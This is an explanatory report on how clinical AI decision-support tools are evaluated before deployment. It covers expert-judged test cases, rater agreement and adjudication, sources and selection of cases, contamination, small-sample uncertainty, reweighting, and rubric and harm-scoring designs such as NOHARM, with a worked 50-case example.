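# Evaluating AI clinical decision support: expert-judged test cases, agreement measures and small samples

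## What a pre-deployment evaluation consists of

In a pre-deployment evaluation, evaluators test a clinical AI tool before anyone uses it on patients. They give the tool a set of patient scenarios, physicians judge its responses, and the judgements are summarized in a figure such as "45 of 50 acceptable".

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) trace it to the 1970s in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. The term is broad. The US Food and Drug Administration, in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), cites a list that includes alerts and reminders, order sets, documentation templates and diagnostic support.

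Much of this software follows IF-THEN rules. If a physician orders a drug that interacts with one already in the chart, a warning appears. These rules are easy to inspect but fire too often. Sutton and colleagues describe the resulting alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many trivial warnings start dismissing the important ones as well. Other systems learn patterns from data, and with language models, a physician can also type a question in ordinary words and get several paragraphs of advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts language models among the most rapidly adopted decision support tools in history. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023 (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 2026). Most of that use was summarizing research and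 writing documentation, so the figure overstates how many physicians ask a model what to do for a patient.

### Why free text needs a human judge

Suppose a program predicts, yes or no, whether a patient will develop sepsis within a day. The evaluators wait a day and count the correct and incorrect predictions. What happened to the patient is the reference standard, the answer or verdict that evaluators treat as correct when they score a tool.

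McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that free text may have no single correct output, since two good physicians can write different treatment plans for the same patient. Automatic scoring is a poor substitute for reading the output. Some methods count the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer, so they give a lower score to a correct answer that is worded differently. Others convert both texts into numbers that represent meaning, which handles paraphrase better but can miss a negation or a changed number. Both methods score "start warfarin" and "do not start warfarin" as very similar.

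The developers of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, considered judging its advice by patient outcomes but chose expert opinion as the standard instead. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the program, gives their reasons. Some patients die despite the best available treatment, and some recover on the wrong antibiotic. Even after sensible advice, laboratory tests may reveal a rare bacterium that no expert would have suspected. The team accepted that, under its standard, MYCIN would count as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

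### From intended use to claim

An evaluation starts by defining the tool's intended use, meaning who will ask it what kinds of questions, about which patients and in what setting. The rest of the evaluation depends on this definition, so a tool for triage nurses in an emergency department needs different cases and raters from one that advises family doctors. Test cases cannot represent a use that has not been defined, and the American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) lists vague descriptions such as "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting" among its warning signs.

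The next component is the cases, which are patient scenarios given to the tool, either invented or drawn from records. They need to resemble the patients the tool will be used for, because textbook presentations make a tool look better than the ambiguous ones common in clinics. Cases can also contain clues to the answer that the tool would lack in practice. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a sepsis-detection model tested on charts that already record antibiotic treatment.

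The tool then produces its outputs. An output is what the tool returns for one case on one run. Evaluators have to establish exactly what they are testing, because vendors update their models and the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. McKinney and colleagues suggest a locked model version, fixed settings and a separate session for each case, so that one patient's details cannot leak into the next patient's answer. They also suggest repeated runs. With only one output per case, evaluators cannot tell how much the tool's answers vary from run to run.

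The raters who score a clinical system's outputs are usually physicians, and they often use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Designing an evaluation includes choosing the raters and deciding what to tell them about the outputs. In MYCIN's first two evaluations, the raters knew that the advice came from a computer, and approval was about 75% both times. Some of their comments were more about the proper role of computers in medicine than about the prescriptions. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed that source of bias for ten meningitis cases. They mixed the program's prescriptions with those of nine human prescribers, ranging from a medical student to Stanford faculty, and put them in random order. Eight outside specialists rated all ten prescriptions for each case without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

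Raters disagree, so evaluators need a way to turn several judgements into one verdict, which is called adjudication. Commonly, a third person settles disputes between two raters. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* lists a study of GPT-4 by Tse and colleagues in which two pediatricians reviewed the drafts and a third resolved their differences. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a study of questions about health records, the verdict was the majority judgement of three physicians. The retinal specialists in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) took turns revising their grades while seeing each other's. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a senior colleague chose the final grade.

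The rule for combining experts' judgments can change the verdict. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compared specialists' majority votes on eye images with the verdicts the same specialists reached after discussion. The two matched closely overall, and when they differed, it was most often because the vote had missed a tiny lesion.

The evaluators then reduce the verdicts to a summary score and have to decide what it counts. The meningitis study supports three defensible scores for MYCIN's ten prescriptions. Of the 80 ratings they received, 52 were favorable, or 65%. Seven of the 10 prescriptions were acceptable to a majority of the eight specialists. All 10 would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified. A single score can also hide the most important errors. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that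 appears in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition.

The last part of an evaluation is the claim that the evaluators or the vendor base on the score. "Two physicians found most of these outputs acceptable" is a report of what happened, while "The tool is safe" goes far beyond it. Claims between these two need a comparison or a threshold, and McKinney and colleagues advise fixing both in advance. A threshold can still turn out to be unrealistic. MYCIN's developers had wanted majority approval in at least 90% of cases before clinical use, but under the blinded design, none of the five Stanford faculty specialists won majority approval in more than 5 of 10 cases.

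### Fifty cases and two physicians

From here on, this report uses an invented evaluation as its worked example. A hospital runs a tool on 50 cases and collects one output for each. Two physicians, A and B, independently rate each output as acceptable or unacceptable.

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 42 | 3 |
| **A: unacceptable** | 2 | 3 |

Each of the 50 outputs is counted in exactly one cell. Both physicians accepted the 42 outputs at top left and rejected the 3 at bottom right. They disagreed on the other 5. Physician A accepted 3 that B rejected, and B accepted 2 that A rejected.

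Those 5 disputed outputs go to a third physician, who rejects 2 of them and accepts 3. The 3 rescued outputs join the 42 that had both votes, which gives the hospital its final verdict of 45 acceptable outputs out of 50. The third physician never looks at the other 45 outputs, the ones on which A and B agreed. (That this number equals the final count of acceptable outputs is a coincidence.)

### Right, agreed on, and repeatable

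Readers of a result like this often confuse three questions: whether the tool is right, whether the raters agree, and whether the result would hold for new cases.

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the raters give the same verdict, and Cohen's kappa adjusts that share for the matches expected by chance. Both measure only the raters' consistency, so anyone can calculate them from the table without knowing whether any output was medically sound. For example, if an output recommends a drug that its maker withdrew last month, and neither A nor B knows about the withdrawal, both might accept it. The output would then be counted among the 42 and raise agreement, even though the advice is dangerous. Adjudication would not catch the error, because it only covers items on which the raters disagree.

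Physicians overlook the same errors. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, 4 of which contained errors. According to the PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error in each faulty draft. If a hospital had picked two of these physicians at random as raters, the chance that both had missed the error in a given faulty draft would have been at least 41% (13/20 × 12/19). The epocrates summary, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), adds that 75% of the participants found the drafts safe. A rater with a rubric and an instruction to look for faults would probably catch more than these participants, who were editing messages to send, but approval from two physicians is still weaker evidence than it sounds.

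In some study designs, a mistake shared by the algorithm and a human grader counts as a correct answer. The 2018 eye-image study was designed this way. If the algorithm and the regional grader gave the same grade to an image that had not gone to adjudication, that grade became the reference standard.

Disagreement does not show that a tool is wrong, either. A reanalysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that two randomly chosen members of the group of meningitis specialists would disagree roughly 4 times in 10 about whether a prescription was acceptable. Yet MYCIN's prescriptions would have covered the treatable organism every time.

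The tool can fail a patient by not recommending something the patient needs, which is an error of omission, or by recommending something the patient should not have, which is an error of commission. Wu and colleagues give the example of an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, for which good advice may include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and instructions on when to come back. Leaving out the antibiotic would be an error of omission, while adding an unnecessary scan or opioids for the pain would be an error of commission.

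Omissions deserve particular attention because they are harder to see. A rater can see a wrong drug in the answer but has to think of a missing test unprompted, and two raters can easily both fail to. Omissions also appear to be the larger problem. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and 4 specialized clinical tools on consultation cases and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Part of that share comes from strict scoring, since their automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. *IatroBench* (2026), which also used a language model for scoring, rated omission and commission harm separately and found higher mean scores for omission in all six models it tested. Mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while the highest mean for commission harm was 0.61.

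Even with flawless raters, the hospital's 50 cases are only a sample of the patients it could have chosen, and another 50 would give a somewhat different count. Yu and colleagues named their small number of cases as the main limitation of the meningitis study. They could hardly have used more, because ten complex cases already meant 100 prescriptions for each specialist to rate.

Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. If 100 hospitals each ran the same tool on 50 cases drawn at random from the same population of patients, and judged the outputs in the same way, each would report its own share of acceptable outputs with an interval around it. About 95 of those intervals would contain the share that the tool would reach over the whole population. No hospital could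 tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them. Testing more cases makes the interval narrower.

The "true value" is the share of outputs that would pass this judging procedure, which may differ from the share that would serve patients well. If the cases are too easy, or if A and B have the same gap in their knowledge, adding more cases of the same kind narrows the interval without correcting the error.

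## Where the test cases come from

The tool's score of 45 out of 50 depends partly on which 50 cases the hospital chose. It might have scored 49 on exam questions, or 30 on puzzles from a medical journal. Evaluators take cases from five main sources, and each affects the score differently.

### Five sources

A vignette is a short patient story that a physician invents for the test. The physician controls every fact, knows the intended answer and can write altered versions of the same case. But real patients mention irrelevant symptoms, forget which pills they take and contradict themselves, whereas physicians writing vignettes tend to include only the facts that matter. This usually inflates the score, because sorting out the relevant facts is a large part of a doctor's work. A careless vignette can lower the score if it omits something a good doctor would need to know and the tool asks for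 it rather than answering.

Exam questions are easy to score, and evaluators can compare the tool with human candidates. But multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options, so a tool can gain points by guessing. With five options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest will score 68% on average (60% + 40% × 1/5). Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, call the existing multiple-choice tests saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to separate them. Exams also don't test how well a tool gathers information. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." An ambiguous question or an outdated answer key can also lower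 a good tool's score.

Published case reports usually include a confirmed diagnosis, which gives evaluators a firm reference standard. But doctors write up the cases they learned from, so the reports leave out ordinary patients and most patients whose illness was never explained. Rare diseases make these cases harder for a model to diagnose, but tidy write-ups make them easier, and a model may also score higher because the report was in its training data.

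Software can also generate synthetic patient records. These avoid most privacy problems, and evaluators can produce as many as they need for a particular kind of patient, such as 80-year-olds with diabetes. But the records contain only the patterns that the generator has learned or that its programmers put in. If a language model wrote them, a similar model may do better on them than on real charts. Combinations of findings that no real patient would have can also mislead a good tool. The number of prompts can also overstate the number of cases. Two benchmarks (standard test sets) of sleep and fitness questions contain 3,271 prompts between them, but *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these came from only 857 synthetic case studies, each split into three or five prompts.

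Real records, or real consultations like those Wu and colleagues used, come closest to the tool's actual work. Evaluators choose the records but control little else. A chart holds only what someone wrote down and the results of tests someone ordered. It may not mention how ill the patient looked, so the tool can lose points for missing something the doctor saw at the bedside. The recorded diagnosis may also be wrong. A chart can inflate the score, too, if it reveals the answer.

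Results can differ widely between sources of test cases. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model in a 2026 study in *Science*. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* that o1 earned a perfect score for clinical reasoning in 98% of the cases in one task, against 35% for attending physicians. On real emergency patients early in their visit, it gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, against about 50% to 55% for physicians. The lead was much smaller on the real patients, but the source of the cases explains only part of the change because the two tasks also measured different skills.

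### Four selection problems

Test cases based on textbook presentations leave out ambiguous patients. In the textbook heart attack, a 60-year-old man has crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm. An 80-year-old woman with diabetes may have only nausea and tiredness during a heart attack, and those symptoms fit many other conditions. If all ten heart attacks in a test set follow the textbook, a tool that would miss hers can still score ten out of ten.

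Models diagnose less accurately when they have less information. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested several models on 104 difficult cases, revealed in three stages. With only the history and physical examination, the best model named the right diagnosis in 42.2% of cases. With basic laboratory results and scans added, the best reached 55.9%. A test case that supplies everything at the start therefore leaves out a stage at which the tool is weaker and the doctor may most want help. A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, as summarized by M3 Global Research, found that models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early, when several were still possible.

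Hard or rare cases distort a score differently, by lowering it. *DxDirector* reports that the best model found the right diagnosis in 36% of the 22,901 cases in RareArena, a collection covering 4,597 rare diseases. The model would probably be much more accurate in an ordinary family clinic.

A test set with only sick patients can also make a tool look better than it is. The review *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* describes a study by Yu and colleagues (not the MYCIN paper) that used 128 photographs of oral lichen planus, an inflammation of the lining of the mouth. ChatGPT-4o correctly diagnosed 76, and 99 after the researchers described the disease's features to it. Every photograph showed the disease, so a program that always answered "lichen planus" would have scored 128. Without photographs of other conditions, nobody can tell whether the description helped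 the model recognize the disease or only made it name the disease more often.

Simply telling a model that a case comes from a quiz can improve its diagnoses. *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* gave two models 150 quiz cases from a neuroradiology journal, with and without a statement that they were quiz cases for experienced radiologists. Its subtitle describes that statement as a key to "higher diagnostic accuracy". A likely reason is that quiz answers tend to be unusual. In a clinic, a tool that favored unusual answers would suggest rare diseases for patients who have common ones.

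Contamination means that a model has seen the test cases during training. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* tested a model released in June 2024 on 322 quiz cases that the journal *Radiology* had published between 1998 and 2023, so the model could have already learned some of the answers. The researchers ran each case in a separate session, but that cannot remove anything the model learned in training. Exposure does not guarantee a high score, however. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, took 459 cases from standard textbooks, each with two to five microscope images, and OpenAI's o3 classified only 31.6% correctly. The safest cases are unpublished or appeared after the model's training data ended.

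A case can include details that doctors learned only after the decision being tested. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used real hospital records of blood diseases, with every stated diagnosis deleted but the descriptive findings from imaging and pathology reports kept. If a bone marrow report describes 60% blasts (immature blood cells), it points to acute leukemia even with the diagnosis deleted. Whether this is a flaw depends on the tool's intended use. A tool that helps interpret marrow reports should be tested with the report, but a tool that advises the admitting doctor should be tested without it, because that doctor would not have it yet. Brodeur and colleagues dealt with the problem by grading the model's diagnoses at three fixed points between triage and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an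 AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

### Microsoft's test on published puzzles

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the others' work. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. *Science* published the peer-reviewed study on October 22, 2026.

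The test uses 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, in which hospital doctors work through a difficult diagnosis. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the paper. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

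Nori and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes how they turned each article into a stepwise encounter:

1. The physician or AI system receives a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the request would have uncovered.
3. It commits to one final diagnosis, which a third language model grades against the published one.

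Hiding a decisive result until someone orders the test removes much of the hindsight in the original articles. But the articles do not record every test that a doctor might reasonably order. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to requests for unrecorded tests, which hinted that the request was off track. The team then had it invent plausible results. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged 8 as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

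To check for contamination, the team held back the 56 newest cases until it had finished designing the system. Most of them were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older cases, which is good evidence that the result was not mainly due to memorization.

The comparison with physicians drew more criticism. For the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience and gave them the 56 newest cases. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. MAI-DxO scored 85.5% across all 304 cases in its most accurate configuration. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected to the artificial conditions, in which physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues. The Stack, in *Microsoft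 says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, asked whether the system was good at "finding zebras" (medical slang for rare diagnoses) rather than recognizing common ones.

In the preprint, Nori and colleagues explain that they banned searching because the original cases are online and a physician could have looked up the answer. They also argue that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team. This is a reasonable defense of the physicians, but it also means that the comparison behind "four times better than doctors" doesn't match hospital practice, where doctors would refer many of these patients to specialists.

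The *Science* version includes data that address part of the criticism. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the 304 cases, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. References therefore narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, so its advantage does not depend entirely on rare diagnoses. The study still did not include specialist teams. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

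The journal cases also include no patients who turned out to be healthy or to have something harmless, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. Testing on these cases therefore cannot show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who has none.

### What public benchmarks contain

Many evaluators use a public benchmark instead of collecting their own cases. Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple examined six benchmarks of health questions. They removed 1,327 of the 20,034 questions because they seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707. GPT-5.2 classified most of these by topic, purpose, type of patient and other features, while a rule-based program labeled the 3,271 sleep and fitness prompts. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 questions and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

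The mix differed sharply from the reasons people visit a doctor's office in the United States:

| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Diabetes appeared in 244 questions, high blood pressure in 139 and obesity in 40, together less than 3% of the total. Only 4.6% of the questions concerned people over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. A 50-case test with the same mix would include about two patients over 65. Malaria appeared in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25, compared with 365 for COVID-19.

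The benchmarks also rarely tested whether a model could read medical documents. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, imaging reports in 3.8% and text copied directly from a medical record in 0.6%. Self-harm appeared in 36 questions. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73, of which 62 came from a collection of online forum posts and only 9 from the newer group of benchmarks that includes simulated chatbot conversations.

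These figures describe questions from the public, so they bear only indirectly on tools for clinicians. Some of the gaps may also be smaller than they look. The age figures depend on clues in the question, so a 70-year-old who does not mention their age could count as a standard adult. People may also ask their doctor about a chronic disease and a chatbot about a new symptom, in which case the two columns should differ. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether models perform worse on the missing topics. A hospital can make the same comparison by setting its 50 test cases beside a year of its own visits.

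### Drawing the sample and reweighting it

A hospital that draws on its own records can select cases in three main ways. In random selection, a computer draws 50 patients from a list of everyone eligible, and each patient is equally likely to be chosen. The sample differs from the list only by chance, but chance differences can be large in a small sample. If 2% of patients have a certain dangerous condition, a random sample of 50 will include none of them about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

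Consecutive selection means taking every eligible patient from a set date until the quota is full. It is simple and stops evaluators from skipping awkward cases, but 50 consecutive patients in January will include many with influenza. Consecutive cases can also come from a source that has already been filtered. Microsoft's 304 cases were published consecutively in the journal, but its editors had chosen them for being instructive.

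In stratified selection, the hospital divides patients into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number from each. This guarantees enough hard or dangerous cases to study. An unweighted average of the results then describes the mix the hospital chose, so the hospital has to reweight the results to describe ordinary practice.

Suppose that the hospital deliberately made 30 of its 50 cases hard, although only 10% of its patients are:

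| | Cases tested | Acceptable | Share acceptable | Share of real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20 | 19 | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 30 | 26 | 86.7% | 10% |

The plain average is 45 out of 50, or 90%. To estimate the figure for ordinary practice, the hospital weights each group's result by that group's share of real patients: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 86.7% = 94.2%. The shares should come from the hospital's records, and someone should label the cases routine or hard before seeing the outputs.

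The reweighted figure depends heavily on the 20 routine cases. One more failure among them would lower it by 4.5 points, while one more failure among the hard cases would lower it by only a third of a point. Either failure would lower the plain average by 2 points. A hospital that mainly wants to know how the tool will do in ordinary practice should therefore test more routine cases.

Reweighting cannot help if a group is missing from the test cases altogether. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients resemble the journal puzzles and that MAI-DxO would diagnose 83% of those correctly. That adds 0.83 percentage points to its overall accuracy in the clinic. The puzzles don't cover the other 99% of patients, so they are consistent with an overall accuracy anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%.

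## How experts judge individual outputs

Once the hospital has its 50 cases and 50 outputs, physician A reads the first output and rates it "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The rating depends partly on the advice and partly on how the evaluators set up the task. They decide which documents A sees, whether A knows that software wrote the advice, whether A works out an answer before reading the advice, and what choices the form offers.

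### What the rater sees

An expert who is given exactly the information the tool received can judge whether its advice was sensible given those facts. If the evaluators also reveal what happened later, the expert can check whether the advice turned out to be right, but hindsight will make the expert harsher. For example, once the expert knows that a scan the next day found a blood clot in the lung, advice that left out the scan looks careless, even if the symptoms had pointed to a pulled muscle.

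A cutoff date reduces this problem when the cases come from long records. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, tested AI systems on the files of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors may treat for decades. The oncologists who wrote the reference answers used their hospital's ordinary record system and were told to ignore anything dated after the cutoff.

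Blinding means hiding information that could sway a rater, most often the source of the output. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynecology experts rated 90 AI answers to questions about high-risk human papillomavirus infection. The researchers replaced the models' names with codes so the experts could not favor a particular model. Coding the names did not remove any general bias for or against AI, because AI had written every answer.

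Blinding is harder when a study includes human answers. A doctor's note may have abbreviations and half sentences, while a language model tends to write complete sentences under neat headings, so a rater can often guess the author without a label. Evaluators can rewrite both in one template, but this risks changing the content. Blinding was easier for the MYCIN team because it was comparing prescriptions, which are short. Evaluators can ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each output, and if the guesses are mostly right, the blinding failed.

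Raters should also not see each other's scores before giving their own. A rater who sees that another has accepted an output may look less carefully for faults, and the second rating then adds little to the first.

A rater can also answer the case before reading the output. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also helps the rater catch omissions, because a physician who has already written "check kidney function" will notice when the tool does not mention it.

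In the study by Moll and colleagues, oncologists answered every question before the researchers ran any AI system, and those answers became the reference standard. But a reference answer can be wrong. In one run, the main system's answers differed from the reference on 115 of 469 questions. A senior hematologist reviewed all 115 and found that 50 (43%) were not clear errors: in 11, the system was right and the reference wrong or incomplete, and in 39, both answers were defensible or the evidence was ambiguous.

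This method suits questions with short answers, such as whether a patient is currently taking a certain drug, but nobody can write out every acceptable treatment plan in advance. For free text, a rater can instead spend two minutes listing what any good answer must contain before reading the output.

### Four ways to record a verdict

Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The tool recommends a suitable blood thinner at the usual dose but leaves out the kidney function test needed to choose the right dose.

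With a yes-or-no form, A might accept this output because any doctor would check the kidneys anyway, and B might reject it because the output should have included that check. They agree about the medicine but have different standards for "acceptable", and the form records only that they disagreed. It also doesn't record severity, so the score would be 45 out of 50 whether the 5 outputs that the hospital finally rejected contained missing follow-up dates or fatal doses. The form does make the rater decide whether the advice is good enough to use, which is its advantage.

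A five-point scale lets experts record degrees of quality. It works better when each point has a written description, called an anchor, because physicians may otherwise give different scores to answers they judge equally good. In the papillomavirus study, an accuracy score of 3 meant "partly correct but with important limitations", and a 4 meant generally correct with only minor omissions.

Averaging the scores then loses much of the information in them. If five experts score one answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, both answers have a mean of 4.2. On the study's safety scale, a 1 meant that the answer contained clearly dangerous advice, so only the first needs an urgent second look. The researchers reduced this problem by having the experts record major errors and potential harm separately from the scores.

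Raters also tend to use only part of the scale. *IPF-RAG*, a study of AI treatment plans for a lung-scarring disease, found that most scores fell between 3 and 5, which it attributes to the generally high quality of the plans. But this in effect turns a five-point scale into a three-point one, which makes loose definitions of agreement easy to meet. One of the study's measures counted two scores as agreeing if they were no more than one point apart. Two raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would meet that standard 78% of the time (7 of the 9 possible pairs).

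Exact agreement is much harder to reach. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, 15 assessors scored AI outputs in ten areas, including accuracy, safety and empathy, on a four-point scale of agreement. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that the average share of exact matches between two assessors ranged from 30.8% to 53.4%. The share rose to between 59.3% and 79.6% when the researchers merged the points into broader categories, so many of the disagreements were about degree. Even then, and with written scoring instructions, about two in five pairs of ratings did not match at the low end of the range.

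Pairwise preference avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters because each rater only picks the better of two answers to the same case. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, had doctors compare answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from specialized medical models, without knowing which model had written which. The doctors judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately, and preferred the smaller medical model 45% to 92% more often than GPT-4o.

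A hospital cannot judge from that result whether either model is safe. In the heart case, an answer that recommended the blood thinner without a kidney check would beat one that recommended aspirin alone and lose to one that mentioned the kidneys, although its own quality is the same in both comparisons. A relative figure such as "45% more often" can also obscure how many ties there were. If raters may call a draw, the figure could describe 29 wins against 20 with 51 draws in 100 comparisons, or about 59 wins against 41 with no draws. John Snow Labs, which trained the medical models, also ran the comparison. Blinding limits how much this could influence the doctors' choices, but the company still chose the tasks and wrote the cases.

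A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored 360 model responses to 30 patient cases in English and Polish. Each model proposed three possible diagnoses. Each diagnosis could earn 1 point for plausibility, 2 for the evidence in favor, 2 for the evidence against and 2 for the right tests. The final diagnosis was worth 2 points, and the decision on whether the patient needed hospital care was worth 1, for a maximum of 24.

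These points show where a model failed. They also determine how much each kind of failure counts, and the total can be a poor measure of what matters. A model that sent home a patient who needed a hospital but did everything else perfectly would score 23 out of 24, while one that made the right decision about the hospital but argued less thoroughly for its second and third diagnoses could easily score 18. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues also reported diagnosis and triage separately, which lets readers find such errors.

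Some rubrics score harm directly. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, used 11 five-point scales, including separate ones for how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and whether the answer omitted critical information. Scoring likelihood and severity separately is useful because a rare but fatal outcome calls for a different response from a common but trivial one. Every scale ran from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent", so physicians had to remember that a 5 for severity of harm was good. The six raters went through the rubric together before they started and discussed unclear ratings, which should catch such misreadings.

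### How NOHARM scores harm

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM to measure how often AI advice could hurt a patient and how badly. In its latest version, physicians rate the individual actions that an AI's answer might recommend, rather than the whole answer. The researchers then check which of those actions each answer contains.

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the chart. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from 4,356 of these consultations and altered details so that nobody could recognize the patients. Specialists from different institutions then reviewed the cases, and every reviewer of a case had to approve both it and its recommendations. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

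The researchers listed possible actions by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case. This produced 17,278 suggestions, which they merged into 4,249 distinct management options, or about 42 per case. An option might be a blood test, a drug at a particular dose or an immediate trip to the emergency department. A physician checked that each option was plausible. If all eight models overlooked a useful step, it could be missing from the list, and omitting it would then not lower a tool's score.

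Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option without seeing each other's ratings. That made 12,747 ratings in all. They used a nine-point scale from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established way for expert panels to judge whether the expected benefits of a medical action outweigh its expected harms. Wu and colleagues joined it to the World Health Organization's definitions of harm, so that one number expresses both whether to take an action and how much a mistake would matter:

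| Score | Should the tool recommend it? | Harm if the tool gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Severe, if omitted |
| 8 | Yes | Moderate, if omitted |
| 7 | Yes | Mild, if omitted |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None assigned |
| 3 | No | Mild, if recommended |
| 2 | No | Moderate, if recommended |
| 1 | No | Severe, if recommended |

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction five days after receiving the cancer drug nivolumab. The reaction has passed, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue treatment. Her doctor asks whether she can. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one. Gemini's answer reads just as fluently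 and includes careful monitoring, so a rater judging only by overall impression might well have accepted it.

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate options. Three scores count as concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. This rule makes sense for the scale's original purpose, where each verdict covers three points. Physicians who score an action 7, 8 and 9, for example, all think the patient should have it.

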